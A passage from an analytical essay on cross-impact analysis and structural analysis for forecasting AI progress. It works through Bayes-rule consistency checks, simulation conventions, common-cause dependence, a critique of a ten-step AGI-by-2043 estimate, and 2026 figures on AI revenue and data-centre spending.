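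Gordon says that one of the method's major benefits is what a panel learns while resolving such conflicts, and repairing them automatically would remove that benefit. But the range check finds few conflicts when the events are unlikely. In one of his examples, the two events have initial probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20, and the probability of the second given the first can be anything from 0 to 1.

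### Gordon's table and Bayes' rule

A stricter test compares the two answers for each pair. The joint probability of A and B equals both P(A) × P(B|A) and P(B) × P(A|B), so the two products must be equal, which is a form of Bayes' rule. Gordon explains his calculations with four unnamed events. Each row below gives one event's initial probability, then its new probability if another event occurs.

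| Event | Initial probability | If event 1 occurs | If event 2 occurs | If event 3 occurs | If event 4 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – |

All twelve conditional probabilities pass the range check. The closest to its limit is the probability of event 1 given event 2, which is 0.60 against a maximum of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. But every pair violates Bayes' rule.

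| Pair | Joint probability, starting from the lower-numbered event | Joint probability, starting from the higher-numbered event | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.125 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.213 | 0.113 | 0.188 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.240 | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.220 | 0.350 | 0.200 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.450 | 0.275 | 0.375 |

One answer implies that events 1 and 2 happen together in 12.5% of futures, and the other implies 24%. For three pairs, the answers also imply effects in opposite directions. For example, event 1 raises the probability of event 3 from 0.75 to 0.85, but event 3 lowers the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.15. This is impossible for conditional probabilities, because if two events coincide more often than they would by chance, learning that either one happened must raise the probability of the other.

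The errors carry over into other quantities. If events 1 and 2 both happen in 24% of futures, event 1 happens without event 2 in only 1%, so the probability of event 1 when event 2 doesn't happen is 0.01/0.60, or about 0.02. If both happen in 12.5% of futures, the same calculation gives 0.21. A government deciding whether to prevent event 2 would draw very different conclusions from the two figures.

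Gordon appears to use these numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, so they aren't evidence of how real panels perform, but they do show how much the range check can miss.

A matrix can also pass both tests even though no set of probabilities for the whole system fits it. Suppose each of three laboratories has an even chance of training a model above a certain size. They compete for the same chips, so a panel says that a success at any of them would cut the chance of each of the others to 0.2. Every answer is within its range, and every pair satisfies Bayes' rule with a joint probability of 0.1. But if each laboratory succeeds in 50 out of 100 possible futures, and each pair succeeds together in 10, then the number of futures with at least one success must be at least 150 − 30 = 120, which is more than the 100 available.

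Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, warn that probabilities collected without guidance can easily be inconsistent, and that it is then hard to tell which are wrong. For the three laboratories, there may be no single wrong estimate. The panel could resolve the inconsistency by raising any of the conditional probabilities or lowering any of the initial ones. Checking one pair at a time would never have revealed the problem.

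### Causes, timing and conditional probabilities

The experts may have answered a different question, though, rather than made a mistake. "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" sounds like a question about causes, and Helmer wanted answers about causes.

In the earlier example, the training run may help to bring about automated research, but automated research in late 2028 can't cause a training run that finished in 2027. An expert who thinks about causes might therefore leave the probability of the run at 0.5 when told to assume that automated research has happened. The conditional probability should be much higher, because automated research is strong evidence that somebody trained a very large model. With the repaired conditional probability of 0.5 for automated research given the run, automated research happens in 30 futures out of 100, and 25 of those include the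 run. The probability of the run given automated research is therefore 25/30, or 0.83.

Neither answer is wrong. One event can affect another without being affected by it, even though a connection between their conditional probabilities always runs in both directions. Bayes' rule applies to those conditional probabilities and can't show whether 0.5 is the right causal answer.

People can also read the question as one about timing. Schindler quotes two researchers, Mitchell and Tydeman, who found that the question often confused participants and that many took it to mean "if A occurs first, how likely is B?" The answer to that question and the answer with A and B swapped needn't give the same joint probability, because one covers futures where A comes first and the other covers futures where B does.

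Gordon's answers for events 1 and 2 can both be right on this interpretation. Suppose that out of 1,000 futures:

- event 2 comes first and event 1 follows in 236;
- event 2 happens alone in 157;
- event 1 comes first and event 2 follows in 7;
- event 1 happens alone in 7;
- neither happens in the other 593.

Event 1 happens in 250 of the 1,000 futures and event 2 in 400, as the table requires. Event 1 follows in 60% of the futures where event 2 comes first, and event 2 follows in half of those where event 1 comes first. This resolves the contradiction only if the panel accepts that event 1 comes first in just 14 futures.

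An analyst who accepts causal or time-ordered answers also can't use the range check, because it relies on the same rules of probability as the Bayes check. Gordon uses this check, so he must mean conditional probabilities, even though he praises the method for making people think about chains of causes.

Careful wording can prevent much of the confusion. To get a conditional probability, the analyst could ask, "Suppose you learn in January 2029 that the training run took place. How likely is it now that automated research happened too?" To get a causal effect, the analyst could ask how that likelihood would change if a government paid for the run.

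### Jackson and Lawton's verdict

Many of these problems were known early on. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) examined the most common version of the method, which combined initial probabilities with conditional probabilities or "impacts". They concluded that its problems with probability made it unsuitable as a quantitative technique in its form at the time. They still recommended it for promoting discussion, and thought some results could serve as a rough guide.

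Schindler reports their point that half the matrix determines the other half. Once a panel has given the initial probabilities and P(B|A), Bayes' rule fixes P(A|B). Nine events therefore need 36 conditional probabilities, not 72. If the panel also estimates the other 36, those estimates will be either redundant or inconsistent with the first set. Asking for both can still test whether the experts understood the question, provided somebody compares the answers.

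Jackson and Lawton also proposed replacing the simulation with upper and lower limits on the probability that several events all happen, or that none do. A single figure would be more precise than the panel's answers justify, because the probabilities of pairs of events don't determine the probabilities of larger combinations. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5 and every pair is independent, so that each pair has a 0.25 probability of happening together. The probability that all three happen could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.125, but the panel's answers don't support that figure over any other in the range.

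Gordon's procedure, published 18 years later, still requires the whole matrix and checks each answer only against its range. Later researchers have tried other ways to make the answers coherent. Salo and colleagues, for example, use mathematical optimisation. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review ten techniques from other industries that AI companies could use. They give cross-impact analysis the weakest of their three grades, "encourage", but "strongly recommend" the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their forecasts after seeing the group's anonymous answers.

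### Part of one simulated play

A panel that goes ahead with Gordon's table next runs the simulation. The program first converts every probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). Event 1 starts with odds of 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. If event 2 occurs, event 1 rises to 0.60, which means odds of 1.5. Event 2 therefore multiplies the odds of event 1 by 4.5. The program works with odds because multiplying a probability could push it above 1, while odds can grow without limit. (Multiplying them for several events in turn is itself an assumption about independence.)

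A single pass through all the events is called a play, and it might begin like this:

1. The program picks event 2 at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.31. This is below event 2's probability of 0.40, so event 2 occurs.
2. The program updates the other events. Event 1 goes from 0.25 to 0.60, event 3 from 0.75 to 0.60, and event 4 from 0.50 to 0.55.
3. The program picks event 4 and draws 0.22. This is below 0.55, so event 4 occurs too.
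4. The program updates events 1 and 3 again.

The last step is ambiguous. Under Gordon's instructions, the program multiplies the *initial* odds of each event, which discards the effect of event 2. Event 3 began with odds of 3, and event 4 multiplies them by 0.41, which gives 1.22, or a probability of 0.55. Event 4 has no effect on event 1, so the probability of event 1 falls from 0.60 back to its initial 0.25.

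Enzer's version, as Schindler describes it, multiplies the current odds, so the effects accumulate. Event 3 has odds of 1.5 after event 2, and multiplying those odds by 0.41 gives 0.61, or a probability of 0.38. Swain and colleagues describe a third convention, which averages the answers for the separate pairs.

| Rule for combining events 2 and 4 | Probability of event 1 | Probability of event 3 |
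|---|---|---|
| Multiply the initial odds | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Multiply the current odds | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Average the two answers | 0.43 | 0.58 |

We can't tell from the panel's answers which row is right, because nobody asked the experts what would happen if events 2 and 4 both occurred. Gordon acknowledges that real interactions may involve three or more events, and that asking about them would make the questionnaire far more complex. A forecaster could at least ask about the few combinations that matter most to the outcome.

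If an event doesn't occur, the program updates the others with a separate set of multipliers, calculated from the initial and conditional probabilities. Once it has determined whether each event occurs, the play ends and the program resets everything for the next one. Gordon and Hayward's 1968 program ran 1,000 plays. For an event that occurs in about half of them, the final probability has a standard error of about 0.016, so a difference of one or two percentage points between runs may be due to chance. With 10,000 plays, the standard error falls to 0.005.

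Running more plays doesn't remove contradictions in the matrix. Suppose the program simulates only events 1 and 2 from Gordon's table. Both events happen in 24% of plays when it tests event 2 first, and in 12.5% when it tests event 1 first. Because it chooses the order at random, both happen in about 18% of plays overall, which matches neither of the panel's answers.

Event 1 still happens in 25% of plays and event 2 in 40%, matching the panel's initial estimates. Gordon suggests that a gap between the initial and final probabilities may indicate inconsistent judgements. Here the gap is zero, even though one joint probability is almost twice the other. A forecaster therefore has to run the Bayes check before the simulation and can't rely on the simulation to reveal the inconsistency.

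### Ranking drivers by rerunning the simulation

An analyst can find out which events matter by changing one input, running the simulation again and comparing the results. Gordon calls this a sensitivity test when the analyst doubts a judgement and wants to know whether it deserves more work. In a policy test, the analyst changes the matrix to reflect a planned action by altering initial probabilities or adding an event.

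One event in Gordon's chemical industry example is greater government intervention in innovation, which has an initial probability of 0.20. He sets this probability to 1 and reruns the matrix.

| Event | Initial probability | Answer in the matrix if government intervenes | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics grows sixfold | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Chemical research moves to computers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
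| Industry expands into textiles | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Each result lies about halfway between the initial probability and the answer in the matrix, probably because the program tests events in random order. In half of the plays, it decides an event before it reaches government intervention, so the intervention can't affect that event. An analyst who read the last column as the effect of the policy would underestimate that effect by about half. Testing the changed event first in every play would fix this. Gordon and Hayward's 1968 program similarly started with the events that had to precede others.

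The same numbers suggest that Gordon's software let effects accumulate, despite what his instructions say. If each new event erased the effects of earlier ones, government intervention would affect declining returns only when the program tested it immediately before declining returns. That happens in one play out of five, which would have raised the probability of declining returns to only about 0.24.

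To rank drivers of AI progress, an analyst could raise each driver's initial probability by the same amount and see how much the outcome's probability changes. This measures a driver's influence but not its uncertainty. In the earlier example with chip supply and a more efficient training method, the outcome had a probability of 0.65. Raising chip supply from 0.95 to 1 increases that to 0.68, while raising the training method from 0.50 to 0.55 increases it to 0.665. Chip supply ranks first because its effect is twice as large, although the training method accounted for more of the outcome's variance.

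A better procedure is to set each driver to 1 and then to 0, record the results as q1 and q0, and calculate p(1 − p)(q1 − q0)². This accounts for each driver's uncertainty, which equal changes ignore. Testing the driver first is important because halving the gap between q1 and q0 would divide the driver's variance by four.

The analyst needs the simulation only if the experts estimated direct effects alone, because it adds the indirect ones. If they gave true conditional probabilities, their answers already include indirect effects. The probability of the outcome given a larger supply of power, for example, would account for the extra chips that the power could run. The analyst can then read q1 straight from the matrix, and a simulation would count the indirect effects twice. The analyst should therefore state in the questionnaire which kind of estimate to give.

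The choice of software can also affect the ranking. Mphahlele and colleagues found that the order of ten events by expected impact could change almost completely with the method used to revise their probabilities. A ranking is more believable if it holds under a different method and under small changes to the answers the experts were least sure of.

### Ranking drivers without probabilities

Structural analysis uses influence scores instead of probabilities. Experts score how strongly each driver directly influences each of the others, and analysts use these scores to calculate the indirect influences. Panula-Ontto describes the best-known version, MICMAC, by the French futures researcher Michel Godet. MICMAC scores can show how strong an influence is or only whether it exists.

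Suppose a panel scores seven factors on a scale from 0 to 3 and finds only five influences:

- power supply on computing power: 3;
- computing power on AI capability: 3;
- computing power on AI companies' revenue: 1;
- government policy on the adoption of AI: 2;
- government policy on security at the laboratories: 2.

A driver's direct influence is the sum of its scores. Policy and computing power each total 4, while power supply totals 3, so policy and computing power seem to matter more than power supply.

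To score two-step influences, the analyst multiplies the scores along each path. Power supply affects capability through computing power, which gives a score of 3 × 3 = 9. It also affects revenue through computing power, with a score of 3 × 1 = 3. When there are many drivers, squaring the matrix does all of these calculations at once.

| Driver | Direct influence | Two-step influence |
|---|---|---|
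| Power supply | 3 | 12 |
| Computing power | 4 | 0 |
| Government policy | 4 | 0 |

Power supply now leads by 12 to 0. The result makes sense, because a shortage of electricity would limit computing power and, in turn, everything that depends on it. A panel that looked only at the direct scores could easily miss this indirect effect.

But policy's two-step influence of zero depends on which influences the panel left blank. Adoption presumably affects revenue, since companies that use AI pay for it. If the panel scores that influence at 3, policy's two-step influence rises from 0 to 6. In a large matrix, a few influences that nobody thought to score could decide which drivers rank highest.

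MICMAC keeps multiplying the matrix by itself until the order of the drivers stops changing. In this example, no path has three steps, so the next multiplication fills the matrix with zeros and gives no useful ranking. The method needs loops, and even a loop may not be enough. Suppose the panel gives revenue an influence of 2 on power supply, because companies spend some of their income on power plants. Computing power and policy still share the lead on direct influence. Power supply leads on two-step influence, revenue on three-step influence, and computing power on four-step influence. The same three leaders then repeat, so the order never settles. A second loop of a different length, such as one in which capability also raises revenue, would eventually settle it.

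Multiplying the scores also inflates long chains. Two strong influences in a row score 9, three times the maximum direct score, although an effect would normally weaken as it passes through more steps. Panula-Ontto makes a related criticism of MICMAC, that it ranks direct and indirect influences separately when an analyst needs to compare them.

His own method, EXIT, treats each score as a fraction of the maximum, at which one factor would completely determine the other, and adds direct and indirect effects. With a maximum of 3 and only the original five influences, power supply would total 2.33 (1 for computing power, 1 for capability and 0.33 for revenue) and policy would total 1.33 (0.67 + 0.67). Power supply still ranks higher, but the margin is far more believable than 12 to 0.

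These totals also include effects on every factor in the system, but a forecaster of AI progress cares mainly about capability. In the five-influence example, power supply and computing power both affect capability and policy doesn't, so policy's high direct score is irrelevant to that forecast. The analyst can correct for this by looking only at the capability column.

Structural analysis is much quicker than a full cross-impact study because experts can score each influence from 0 to 3 without worrying about coherence. But it leaves out uncertainty, so the panel still has to estimate how predictable each leading driver is.

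## Where independence is assumed and what the error costs

Cross-impact analysis began as an attempt to stop treating events as independent. Schindler reports that Gordon and Hayward developed their 1968 version partly in response to a criticism of the Delphi technique, and that they started from the idea that most events are connected in some way. Gordon later wrote that it is hard to imagine an event that has no effect on later ones. Yet the method still assumes independence in several places that an analyst can easily overlook.

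### Independence inside the cross-impact procedure

A panel can assume independence as early as its first estimates. In the earlier data-centre example, an expert who judges the record training run in isolation gives it a probability of 0.2. Its overall probability is 0.4, and doubled spending would raise it to 0.6. Multiplying the expert's 0.2 by the 0.5 probability of doubled spending gives a joint probability of 0.1, a third of the correct 0.3.

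A simulation can correct the error of assuming independence, but only if the program suits the kind of probability the experts gave. Gordon and Hayward's program left all other probabilities unchanged when an event failed to happen. If it tests spending first and starts the training run at 0.2, the run's probability rises to 0.6 in the half of trials where the spending happens and stays at 0.2 in the rest, which averages to the correct 0.4. If the experts had already allowed for spending and reported 0.4, the same program would average 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.5, which is too high. Enzer criticised the program because it made no adjustment when events failed to happen, which made it unclear what the initial probabilities included.

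Gordon's 1994 procedure has the reverse problem. It adjusts the other events when one fails to happen, but in doing so it assumes that the initial probabilities already allow for everything. Given the 0.2 estimated in isolation, it would calculate the probability of the run without extra spending as (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6)/0.5, which is −0.2.

An analyst may also choose events that are independent of each other because this simplifies the analysis. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, applied such a filter in its work on AI. Dropping one of two overlapping events reduces the number of questions, but if an analyst drops an event because it influences others, the matrix loses the influences it is meant to capture. The filter can also miss a common cause that isn't on the list. High interest rates could stop both a chip factory and a power plant, for example, even though neither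 project affects the other.

The formulas for updating probabilities also add restrictions. The 1968 formula could change an event's probability p by at most p(1 − p). An event at 0.5 could rise to 0.75, but an event at 0.05 could never rise above 0.0975, even if an expert thought another event would make it almost certain. Unlikely events therefore stayed close to independent whatever the experts believed, and Enzer objected to this too.

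Working with odds removes that limit but adds a subtler assumption. A program that multiplies the current odds, as Enzer's did, treats two events as separate evidence about a third. This is valid if the two are independent of each other both in futures where the third event happens and in futures where it doesn't. If both events are signs of the same underlying change, the program counts that change twice.

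Experts also judge events only in pairs, which leaves the probabilities of larger combinations undetermined. Schindler reports that Norman Dalkey wanted either estimates for those combinations or a better assumption about them.

A standard matrix also has only one entry per pair, so it treats the effect of an event as independent of its date. Suppose the training run has a probability of 0.7 if spending doubles in 2027 but only 0.3 if it doubles in late 2028, when little time remains. If spending doubles in 2027 in three-quarters of the futures where it doubles at all, the entry is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A forecaster should no longer use that figure if spending still hasn't doubled by mid-2028. The 1968 formula did reduce an event's impact as the forecast date approached, but at a constant rate that its designers admitted they could hardly justify. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology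 for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) lists relationships that change over time among the problems that better computation can't readily solve, and suggests that careful questioning of experts might help.

### Three conditions and a common cause

Suppose rapid growth in AI capabilities depends on three conditions, each with a probability of 0.5: chip makers expand their output, investors keep funding AI companies, and utilities connect new data centres on time. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the probability that none holds is also 0.125.

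Now suppose that the economy is equally likely to go through a boom or a bust. In a boom each condition has a probability of 0.8, in a bust 0.2, and the conditions have no further effect on one another. Each condition still has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so a panel that compared only the initial probabilities would notice no difference. But the probability that all three hold is now

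0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.256 + 0.004 = 0.26.

| Conditions that hold | If independent | With boom or bust as a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| One | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| Two | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.125 | 0.26 |

The two extremes, in which all three conditions hold or none do, are now the most likely results, and each is more than twice as likely as before. A forecaster who assumes independence can be too high or too low, depending on the question. If the outcome needs all three conditions, the forecaster's 0.125 is less than half the correct figure. If any one of them is enough, the forecaster's answer is 0.875 and the correct figure is 0.74. The average number of conditions that hold is 1.5 with or without independence.

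The error grows as the list gets longer. With ten such conditions, assuming independence gives a probability of about 0.001 that all ten hold, while accounting for the common cause gives 0.054, about 55 times as much.

The same example shows how multiplying odds counts a common cause twice. Any two conditions both hold with probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34, so learning that one holds raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, which multiplies its odds by 2.125. If two conditions hold, a program that multiplies the odds once for each gets about 4.5, or a probability of 0.82 for the third, when the correct probability is 0.26/0.34, or 0.76. The first few conditions reveal most of what there is to learn about the economy, so later ones should change the estimate little. But if nine of ten conditions held, the program would give the tenth a probability of 0.999,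 although it is only 0.8 even when a boom is certain.

A matrix of pairs would reveal part of the problem. When three events each have a probability of 0.5 and each pair has the same joint probability, the probability that all three happen plus the probability that none happens equals 1 − 3 × 0.5 + 3 × (the joint probability of a pair). This total is 0.25 if the pairs are independent and 0.52 in the boom-or-bust case. But the pairs don't determine how the total divides between the two outcomes.

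Even when every pair is independent, the probability of all three conditions holding can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, as in the earlier example. Four equally likely futures can produce either extreme. In the first case, all three conditions hold in one future, and a different single condition holds in each of the other three. Each condition then holds in two of the four futures and each pair in one, as independence requires, and the probability of all three is 0.25. In the second case, every yes and no is swapped, so one future has none of the conditions and each of the others has two. The probabilities for single conditions and pairs are unchanged, but the probability of all three is 0.

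### Events that bend a trend

The common cause matters differently when the forecast is a level rather than a yes or no. Trend-impact analysis applies possible events to an extrapolated trend. The Millennium Project (2024), a futures research organisation, lists the method among Gordon's contributions to the field. In the conventional version, as Ray, Rai and colleagues (2017) describe it, the analyst projects a baseline from historical data, lists future events with their impacts on the trend, and runs a simulation that combines the baseline and the events into a range of scenarios.

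Suppose the baseline for yearly spending on AI data centres is $800 billion and each of the three conditions would add $100 billion. The average forecast is $950 billion whether or not the conditions are independent, because averages add up, but the spread depends on how the analyst simulates them. If the analyst draws each condition separately, spending reaches $1,100 billion in 12.5% of simulated futures and has a standard deviation of about $87 billion. Drawing boom or bust first raises those figures to 26% and about $114 billion. The common cause therefore matters to a planner who has to prepare for the highest plausible demand for electricity, though not to one who needs only the average.

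An analyst doesn't have to draw the events separately. Gordon recommends putting cross-impact matrices inside other models, and an analyst could use one to decide which events happen together. The analyst would still have to estimate the impacts correctly. Atiya and Saleh (2009), in *A neural network based dynamic forecasting model for Trend Impact Analysis*, credit Trend Impact Analysis with using expert judgement to deal with unprecedented events, while Ray and colleagues say it can't handle unprecedented technologies or rare events. Experts can add such an event to the list, but the historical data can't help them estimate its impact.

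### A driver that does nothing

Dependence can also lead a government to list the wrong driver. Suppose the outcome, reaching some level of AI capability by the end of 2028, has a probability of 0.8 if chip makers expand their output and 0.2 if they don't, and nothing else affects it directly. Suppose also that the probability of a leading AI company building a new headquarters, like that of each of the three conditions, is 0.8 in a boom and 0.2 in a bust.

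The headquarters has no effect on AI capability. But news that the company is building it makes a boom more likely, and raises the probability of greater chip output from 0.5 to 0.68. The probability of the outcome is then

0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61.

Without the headquarters, the same calculation gives 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.39. An analyst who reads q1 and q0 from a correct set of conditional probabilities therefore finds an influence of 0.22. By the formula p(1 − p)(q1 − q0)², the headquarters accounts for a variance of 0.0117.

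Chip output still ranks well ahead, at 0.09. But suppose we add a research breakthrough that is unrelated to the economy and has a probability of 0.5. It raises the probability of the outcome by 0.1 if it happens and lowers it by 0.1 if it doesn't, so it accounts for a variance of only 0.01. The breakthrough therefore ranks below the building, even though it makes a real difference to the outcome.

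### Learning that an event happened and making it happen

The headquarters belongs in a forecaster's ranking because it is easy to observe, and seeing it under construction is a good reason to raise the forecast from 0.5 to 0.61. It is useless to a government that wants to speed up or slow down AI. If a government paid for the building regardless of the economy, a boom would be no more likely, so the probabilities for chip output and the outcome would both stay at 0.5.

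| Event | Outcome if you learn that it happens | Outcome if you learn that it doesn't | Outcome if someone makes it happen | Outcome if someone prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output expands | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The economy booms | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Company builds a headquarters | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Foresight researchers have sometimes confused these columns. Roponen and Salo define a cross-impact as how many times more likely one event becomes once we know that another occurs. For the headquarters, that is 0.61/0.5, or about 1.2. They point out that this doesn't depend on which event comes first, so it clearly refers to learning. They add that experts using many of the early methods thought about causal relations instead. Turoff and Banuls (2011) describe the aim of cross-impact analysis as inferring causal relationships from what participants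 would learn, by having them assume they know for certain how an event turned out. In the example, knowing for certain about the headquarters changes a participant's estimate by 11 percentage points, but the causal relationship an analyst would infer from that change doesn't exist.

Gordon's policy test carries the same risk. If the experts gave conditional probabilities, setting the headquarters' probability to 1 and rerunning the matrix would attribute to the headquarters effects that the boom caused.

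The right question to ask an expert therefore depends on who will use the answer. Someone choosing which developments to monitor should ask how news of the headquarters would change the forecast, and the variance formula requires these answers too. Someone choosing what to fund or restrict should ask how likely the outcome would be if a donor paid for the headquarters regardless of the economy. A panel doesn't have time to answer both questions for every pair, but could for the few drivers at the top of the ranking. A large difference between the two answers would suggest a common cause.

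The panel can then test a suspected common cause by asking, "If you already knew the economy was booming, would news of the headquarters change your estimate?" In the example it wouldn't, because the probability of the outcome in a boom is 0.68 with or without the headquarters. The boom then belongs on the list of drivers, and the panel can remove the headquarters.

### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

For an essay contest, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043, defining AGI as AI that can learn to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and arrived at 0.4%.

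| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
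| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", and discuss two ways it could be unfair. It might leave out other routes to AGI, or the ten figures might be closer to unconditional probabilities than to conditional ones. The second would mean that the estimate neglects correlation. If success at one step makes success at the others more likely, and the later figures don't reflect this, the product will be too low, just as 0.001 was too low for the ten boom-or-bust conditions.

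They reply that their figures do reflect the dependence between steps. They argue that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, so they gave that step a substantially higher probability than they would have given it alone. They lowered the probabilities of other steps because computers that can think and talk would alarm the public and rival governments, making regulation and war more likely. Dependence can therefore lower the final figure as well as raise it.

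If the reply is right, the multiplication is sound, because the steps don't have to be independent as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. The same is true of the chains on a futures wheel. For the boom-or-bust conditions, the successive probabilities are 0.5, 0.68, 0.76 and 0.79, rising towards 0.8, and multiplying ten of them gives the correct result of 0.054. A critic therefore has to show that particular probabilities are too low given the steps before them.

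The 46% for chips and power is a good candidate. This step and the cost of running an AGI both depend on how much computing an AGI needs, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider very uncertain. They write that manufacturing would be easy if AGI took around 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, and nearly impossible if it took a billion. But if an AGI runs for less than $25 an hour, it probably doesn't need much computing.

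An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose computing needs are low with probability 0.2 and high with probability 0.8. Running costs fall below $25 with probability 0.7 if needs are low and 0.025 if they are high, which makes 16% overall, as in the table. Production of chips and power is sufficient with probability 0.9 if needs are low and 0.3 if they are high, which makes 0.42 overall. If we learn that costs have fallen below $25, the probability that needs are low rises from 0.2 to 0.14/0.16 = 0.875. The probability of sufficient production is then 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.83, almost twice the unconditional 0.42 and well above 46%.

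Yet replacing 46% with 83% raises the final answer only from 0.4% to 0.7%, and even replacing it with 100% would raise the answer to just 0.9%. Correcting one missed correlation therefore can't bring the result up to 10%, the judges' lowest estimate. Critics would have to show that most of the ten figures in the table are consistently too low, because reaching 10% would require their geometric mean to rise from 58% to 79%. Such a systematic error is possible, since a world that has already achieved the first three steps is probably one where research goes unusually well, and people may find it hard to keep that in mind when estimating the fourth and fifth.

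A forecaster can check the estimates by reordering the steps. Coherent probabilities give the same product in any order, so the forecaster could start with chips and power, then estimate the cost of running an AGI given that production has grown, and continue through all ten steps. If the new product were 3%, some of the original figures could not have been fully conditional. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention that other orders might suit some steps better, but leave readers to try them.

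Correct conditional probabilities don't answer the objection that society could reach the outcome by other routes. If it could do so without cheap robots, for example, the product would exclude some futures that should count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept the steps generic to avoid this. Removing robots from the list would raise the product to about 0.7%.

### When independence is good enough

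Assuming independence saves a lot of work. Roponen and Salo give the example of eleven factors with three possible outcomes each, which can combine in 177,147 ways. A panel that treats the factors as independent needs only 22 probabilities, two for each factor, because the third follows from the other two. Nobody could estimate the probability of every combination directly, so every practical method has to simplify.

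Assuming independence does no harm when a forecaster needs only an average, as in the spending example. The assumption can also be exactly true if the list includes the common cause. A full description of ten conditions plus the state of the economy takes 2,047 probabilities. If the conditions are independent of one another in both a boom and a bust, 21 are enough, one for the boom and two for each condition. Roponen and Salo use this kind of information to make their own estimates faster and more accurate.

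Assuming independence may also be accurate enough when the common cause is weak. Suppose each of the three conditions has a probability of 0.55 in a boom and 0.45 in a bust. The probability that all three hold is then 0.129, compared with 0.125 under independence. An expert panel that assumed independence but wrongly put each initial probability at 0.55 instead of 0.5 would get 0.166, an error about eleven times as large as the one from ignoring the common cause. In this case the panel should spend its time on the initial probabilities. With the original 0.8 and 0.2, ignoring the common cause produces an error about three times as large as the panel's.

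Weak dependence between conditions matters more when there are many of them. Learning that one condition holds may raise the probability of another only from 0.5 to 0.505, which is too small a change for any panel to detect by asking about pairs. But with ten such conditions, the probability that all of them hold is 47% higher than independence implies.

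## How the drivers of AI progress depend on one another

The harm in treating the drivers of AI progress as independent depends on how strongly they are linked. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to five links. The table shows the direction of each link and how well it has been measured.

| Link | Effect on AI progress | How well measured |
|---|---|---|
| Capability brings in money, which buys compute | Speeds it up | The sums are fairly well known, but capability's effect on them isn't |
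| AI systems do AI research | Speeds it up | Mostly by AI companies, about themselves |
| Better algorithms need more compute | Makes both grow or stall together | By small experiments, extrapolated a long way |
| Chips, memory and power run short | Slows several drivers at once | By a few reported delays and cancellations |
| Capable systems cause incidents, which halt training | Slows it down | The dates are known, the effect isn't |

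### Capability, money and compute

A more capable model attracts customers and investors, and the company spends their money on compute to train an even more capable model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this an economic feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times its total for all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to a filing with US regulators reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's run rate is less certain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion, and a few weeks later, in October, PYMNTS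 put it near $50 billion.

Much of the money goes into data centres. In January, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $640 billion for 2026, and by spring they had raised this to about $725 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined guidance at the end of October at $720–740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

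Spending clearly buys compute, but it is much harder to estimate how much revenue a given gain in capability brings in, because customers also respond to prices and rivals' products. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors' expectations largely finance the laboratories' budgets, so revenue is not the main source. If investors lost confidence, spending could fall at several laboratories and cloud companies in the same quarter, even while the models kept improving. Investor confidence is therefore a common cause of spending across these companies, like the boom in the earlier example.

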